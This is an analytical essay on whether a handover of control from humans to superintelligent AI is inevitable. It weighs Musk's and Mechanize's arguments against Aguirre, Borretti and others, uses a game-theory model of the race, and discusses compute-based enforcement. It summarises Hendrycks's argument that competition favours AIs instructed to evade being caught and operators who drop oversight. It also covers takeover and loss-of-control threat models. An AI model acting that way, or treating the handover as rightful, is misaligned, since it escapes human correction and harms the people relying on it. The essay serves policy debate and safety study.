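Successionism relieves all five at once. If AI is humanity's rightful heir, its builders are heroes, humans becoming obsolete is like parents being succeeded by their children, and extinction is a step towards something better. If the succession is also destined, its builders are on the right side of history, progress continues as usual, and nobody is to blame.

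The bootloader phrase would fit among what Kulveit calls "narratives of inevitability", though he does not discuss it. It can present obsolescence as success, as it did when Musk used it in October 2026. It also makes building AI seem like part of a program that is already running. But the metaphor doesn't always comfort people. In 2014 Musk used it to express dread, which would have added to the strain.

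Explaining why a belief spreads does not refute it. Kulveit acknowledges this by setting aside the question of truth for most of his essay, though he considers successionism false and dangerous. The same kind of explanation applies to his own side, since people who fear death and obsolescence have a motive to believe that humans are irreplaceable. He illustrates his theory with quotations but doesn't measure whether AI builders feel these tensions or whether successionism relieves them. A survey could test his prediction that the strain is greatest among people closest to AI development. Until someone runs one, his account is mainly a reason for AI builders to be suspicious of any argument that portrays them as heroes.

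In an appendix, Kulveit answers the successionists directly. He says they often defend the modest claim that some form of succession might one day be desirable, then act as if they had shown that the succession now likely to happen would be good. By Faggella's own standard, a worthy successor must be so capable and so morally valuable that people would gladly let it determine the future. To justify welcoming the machines that companies are building, a successionist would have to show that those machines meet this standard, not just that some possible machine could.

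## Is the handover inevitable?

Someone can dread being replaced by machines and still believe that nobody can prevent it. Obsolete's *Human level AI is not inevitable* describes this belief as perhaps the most common reply to warnings about AI: the technology is too useful not to build, and if careful people hold back, careless ones will go ahead. The bootloader metaphor only hints at a process that runs by itself, whereas this reply gives reasons. In full, the argument goes roughly like this:

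1. People can build superintelligence.
2. Companies and countries compete, so somebody will build it.
3. No person or state can stop this alone, and joint restraint will fail.
4. Humans cannot control something whose abilities far exceed their own.
5. So humanity's role is to start superintelligence, which will then take over.

People who call the handover inevitable often add that one may as well take part. That advice needs an argument beyond the forecast, because being certain that a riot will happen is not a reason to throw a brick.

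### The case for inevitability

Musk made almost the whole argument for inevitability in July 2026, in The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (2026). He guessed that AI would exceed the sum of human intelligence in about five years. He thought it unlikely that humans would still be in control in ten, just as chimpanzees could hardly be in charge of much cleverer beings. "Even if I wanted to stop it, I couldn't," he said, citing his own career. He had helped to found OpenAI as a counterweight to Google, and then some of its staff left to start Anthropic, which he considered the current leader. He had not meant to speed AI up, but it seemed to him that "all roads lead to acceleration". He said one could be sad about that or "join the club".

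He told Isaacson much the same in October. In Huxiu's translation, he said that AI might still threaten human survival, but that no individual could halt a global technological race. He said he could either watch or take part, and that taking part might let him correct the technology's course. He expected a superintelligence to treat people much as people treat chimpanzees in a nature reserve, by marking out a boundary and leaving them to live their lives.

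Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, who run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, make the historical case for inevitability in *The future of AI is already written* (2025). They compare humanity to a stream flowing into a valley, where barriers can delay the water but can't change where it ends up. They argue that each invention depends on earlier ones, and once those exist the next tends to follow quickly, often from several people at once. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same process for smelting aluminium. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876.

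Barnett and his co-authors also try to explain why restraint sometimes works. Countries could restrict nuclear power because coal, gas and dams do the same job, but nuclear weapons have no substitute, so many countries built them despite efforts to limit their spread. When Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, smugglers got the designs out. American efforts to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s collapsed within five years. Their general rule is that people cannot prevent a technology that offers quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages. They think AI that replaces workers is such a technology. A company could build a thousand cleaning robots without hiring anyone, whereas a better vacuum cleaner still needs a person to push it.

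That is an argument about jobs, and machines could do all the work without being in charge. Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that competition will push companies and armies to hand over decisions as well as tasks. Managers will stop checking an AI that has been right for months, because checking costs money and rivals who skip it will pull ahead. He also argues that selection will favour unscrupulous AIs. If one company tells its AI not to break the law and another tells its AI not to get caught breaking it, the second AI has more options, so it will tend to do better and other companies will copy it.

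Hendrycks does not think this outcome is certain. He proposes designing AIs' motivations carefully, limiting what they can do and building institutions that encourage cooperation. This fits his theory that selection favours whatever the environment rewards, because people still control much of AI's environment. If courts fined companies more than their AIs gained by breaking the law, law-abiding AIs would have the advantage. But there may be little time to arrange this. Hendrycks notes that many generations of AI could pass in minutes, and that once AIs develop their own successors, humans will have less influence over them.

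### Forecasts with conditions

Hendrycks qualifies his forecast with "if current trends continue", and Musk often attaches a condition too. He told The Economist to expect an age of abundance "assuming that there's not World War III", and his estimates of the human share of intelligence assumed continued growth. A conditional forecast leaves the outcome open and can be a reason to change the trend, like a doctor's warning that a patient will lose a leg unless he stops smoking. If a world war could stop AI, then AI depends on chips, electricity and people, all of which governments can also affect in peacetime.

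Musk drops the condition when he calls AI's progress "inexorable". In *On Inevitability*, Borretti (2026) objects that words like "inevitable" cover the entire future, in which almost anything may happen. He accepts that machines can probably surpass the brain, since evolution built it without being able to plan ahead. But he argues that people use what is likely in a million years to decide what they should do now. He compares this to reasoning that since one will die someday, it may as well be today. He suggests saying "inevitable within *n* years" instead.

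The claim that the handover is inevitable is much harder to defend if it includes a date. Barnett and his co-authors accept that barriers can cause delay, and a thirty-year delay would matter a great deal to anyone trying to make superintelligence safe before it is built.

Cases of simultaneous discovery show that an invention rarely depends on one inventor. If Alexander Graham Bell had taken up another trade, the world would still have had telephones, because Elisha Gray was developing one too. But nobody was trying to stop both men, so their case is weak evidence about what happens when governments try to stop everyone from developing a technology.

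Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, points out that the Aztecs put wheels on toys but never on carts. He also complains that the theory is unfalsifiable, since its defenders can always say that an abandoned technology offered no decisive advantage. Barnett and his co-authors do something like this with human cloning, which they admit looks like a genuine counterexample but discount because it would take decades to give anyone an edge. Their explanation is plausible, though, and their rule yields a prediction about AI that could prove wrong.

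### One developer's choice and everyone's

Musk is probably right that he could not stop AI alone, but that doesn't mean people couldn't stop it by acting together. In 1967, Sweden's drivers all switched to the other side of the road on a single morning, a change no driver could have made alone.

The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) calls the supposed inevitability of superintelligence "a choice masquerading as fate" in the online version of *Keep the Future Human*. He agrees that competition makes it very difficult for any one party to stop, so he wants governments to restrain companies and international agreements to restrain governments.

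An example with invented numbers shows how such a choice could seem inevitable. Two developers must each decide whether to race or hold back. The table gives one developer's payoff, and the other faces the same choice.

| | The other holds back | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 4 | 0 |
| **Race** | 3 | 2 |

Let *p* be the chance that the other developer holds back. Holding back is worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. Holding back is better when 4*p* > *p* + 2, which is when *p* is above 2/3. A developer that puts the chance at 80% expects 3.2 from holding back and 2.8 from racing, so it holds back. At 50%, the figures are 2 and 2.5, so it races.

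Belief in inevitability can therefore be self-fulfilling. If each developer is convinced that the other will race, both race and get 2, although both could have had 4. Each can then cite the other's behaviour as proof that its prediction was right.

The more rivals a developer has, the harder it is to trust that all of them will hold back. Suppose it has four rivals, and any one of them could leave it behind by racing. If it thinks each rival is 90% likely to hold back, independently of the others, the chance that all four do is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. That is just under the 2/3 it needs to hold back itself, so it races even though it thinks each rival probably won't. A public agreement could help by raising its confidence in all four at once.

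Now suppose that racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3. In the two-developer case, racing is then worth 3*p* + 2, which is more than 4*p* whatever the value of *p*. Even a developer that is sure the other will hold back does best by racing, so trust no longer helps and restraint needs enforcement. A guaranteed penalty of more than 2 for racing would make holding back the better choice whatever the other developer did. A penalty between 1 and 2 would make it better only for a developer that trusted the other enough. If inspectors caught racing only half the time, the penalties would have to be twice as large.

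Which version is closer to reality depends partly on whether the winner could control what it built. This is a weakness in the inevitability argument, because competition is fierce when the expected prize is enormous, but the winner may not get to keep it if humans cannot control superintelligence. Aguirre says the United States and China would be racing to determine "which nation superintelligence gets first". Borretti makes the same point about profits, which he expects to go to the machines.

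If leaders came to believe this, racing alone would look much less attractive. It would keep some appeal, because weaker systems bring in money and military power along the way and nobody knows exactly where control would fail. Someone who expects an uncontrollable AI to be friendly, as Musk tends to, may still want to build it.

### Whether restraint can work

Both sides cite nuclear weapons as evidence. Barnett and his co-authors count them as a failure of restraint, but Borretti notes that Indonesia, Sweden and Switzerland once wanted the bomb and none of them has it. Restraint limited the spread of nuclear weapons after their invention. Limiting the spread of superintelligence would not be enough if the first one built could escape human control.

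In another respect, AI should be easier to restrain than nuclear weapons. Even North Korea built a bomb, whereas Borretti counts only two countries in the AI race, the United States and China, and two companies at the frontier. His count of companies is probably too low, since Musk told The Economist that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, was getting close to Anthropic's Fable, which he considered the smartest model. But a handful of developers would still be far easier to monitor than thousands.

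Aguirre's example is the cloned or genetically engineered soldier, which armies could probably produce but have chosen not to. He admits that major powers have rarely been stopped from developing something they badly want, so his plan begins with the United States and China each deciding that superintelligence would be against its national interest. That will be harder than giving up cloned soldiers, because a cloned soldier would take about eighteen years to grow up, while a better AI model can be useful on the day of its release.

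To enforce an agreement, Aguirre would limit the computing power that developers can use to train and run AI. Advanced chips are hard to make in secret because one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print them, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures most of them. The chips could carry security features similar to those behind secure boot, and stop working unless a regulator kept renewing their licence. A chip's reply time to a message could also show roughly where it is, because no signal travels faster than light and a fast enough reply must come from nearby.

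Regulators would have to keep tightening the limits for them to stay effective. Aguirre cites a finding that image recognition has needed about 2.5 times less computation each year for the same performance. If the most capable AI improved at that rate, developers would need only about a hundredth of the computing power to match today's performance after five years. Musk thinks China is closer than most people realise to making its own chip-printing machines. These are reasons to expect restraint to become harder with time, but they don't show that it is impossible now.

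Some politicians want to prevent a handover. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligence and pause advanced AI development in the United States (Reason, *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, 2026). It has not become law. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Britain will pursue an agreement during its 2027 G20 presidency.

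Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued on a Carnegie Endowment podcast for a stricter approach, in which the United States, China and other countries would band together to stop superintelligence. His colleague Rob Bensinger also says an international ban is still possible. A bill and a call for talks show that some governments and legislators take restraint seriously, but neither has yet imposed any limits.

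The US government has intervened at least once. Musk's interviewer, Zanny Minton Beddoes, said that it had threatened export controls to prevent the wide release of Anthropic's Mythos because of the cybersecurity risks. Musk said that Amazon had spotted the danger and called the White House, and that the government should have this power. But this concerned the release of one model, and Musk was certain that Anthropic already had something much better in-house.

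Musk has proposed a modest form of cooperation himself. Leading developers, including Chinese ones, would talk every week or two and test each other's new models before release. If a developer ignored a serious danger, its rivals would alert the government. He agreed that they all want to be first, but thought this would give them a motive to find each other's faults. In July he said he would set aside personal differences with OpenAI's Altman if they had to talk. By October he was telling Isaacson that including OpenAI would be hard because trust had broken down.

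The race to build AI continues. SpaceX, which now includes Musk's AI company, has bought the coding-tool company Cursor for $60 billion. Musk also told Isaacson that he had supplied Anthropic with computing power when it urgently needed some.

### What losing control would mean

Aguirre accepts that humans could not control a superintelligence. He compares a person trying to control one to a fern trying to run General Motors. Even if the company's bylaws required it to do what the fern wanted, the fern could not keep up. He bases this partly on Ashby's law of requisite variety, a principle from the study of control systems, which is roughly that a controller needs at least as many possible responses as the system it controls has ways of behaving. He acknowledges that the formal results are less thorough than a mathematical proof, and hopes that a very different design might be provably safe.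 But he concludes that people should not build superintelligence and calls for an end to the race to build it, which Musk joined because he accepted the same premise.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, people could stay in control of what they care about without directly commanding AI, as an airline passenger can choose a destination without flying the plane. Humans who are only "along for the ride", as Musk puts it, don't have that choice, and neither do the chimpanzees in his reserve analogy, however comfortable they are.

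The chimpanzee comparison leaves out the influence over an AI's starting goals that Bostrom described, since chimpanzees had no part in designing humans. However, Chin and colleagues argue that, under the definition they use, people can lose control to systems far below superintelligence because AI disrupts the things people rely on. A handover could therefore be well under way before anyone built a superintelligence.

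### Whether to join in

In August Musk told Cursor's employees that AI would inevitably become impossible to control, so his company had to build it first. Landymore asks why it would matter who built it first if nobody could control it. A possible answer is that the builder could still choose the AI's starting values. Musk wants AI to be curious and "maximally truth-seeking", and expects such an AI to look after humanity.

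Joining the AI field to influence it makes sense only for someone whose influence would do more good than their participation does harm. Musk's record is discouraging, since he entered the field to counter Google and, by his own account, accelerated AI. His record also weakens the idea that one person's choice makes no difference. If helping to found one company changed the pace of the industry, staying out might have changed it too.

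Mechanize's essay ends with an invitation for software engineers to "help accelerate the inevitable". Drago takes this as a sign that the outcome needs help and so is not inevitable. But someone can consistently believe that an outcome is certain and want it sooner. Barnett and his co-authors want it sooner because they expect full automation to bring longer lives and great abundance. That argument is about whether automation would be good, and people who disagree with it have no reason to help just because automation is coming.

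Musk doesn't rely only on inevitability. He told The Economist that even if there were a stop button, "we probably shouldn't press it", because the most likely outcome is abundance for everyone. When Minton Beddoes asked whether he would board a rocket with a 10% to 20% chance of killing him, he replied, "Yes, but let's say you can't do anything about it." That changes the question from whether to board to how to behave once everyone is aboard. The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity* observed that his decision to look on the bright side "conveniently serves his own interests". Because he now doubts that anyone should stop AI, his opinion that nobody can stop it is weaker evidence than the same opinion from someone who wanted it stopped.
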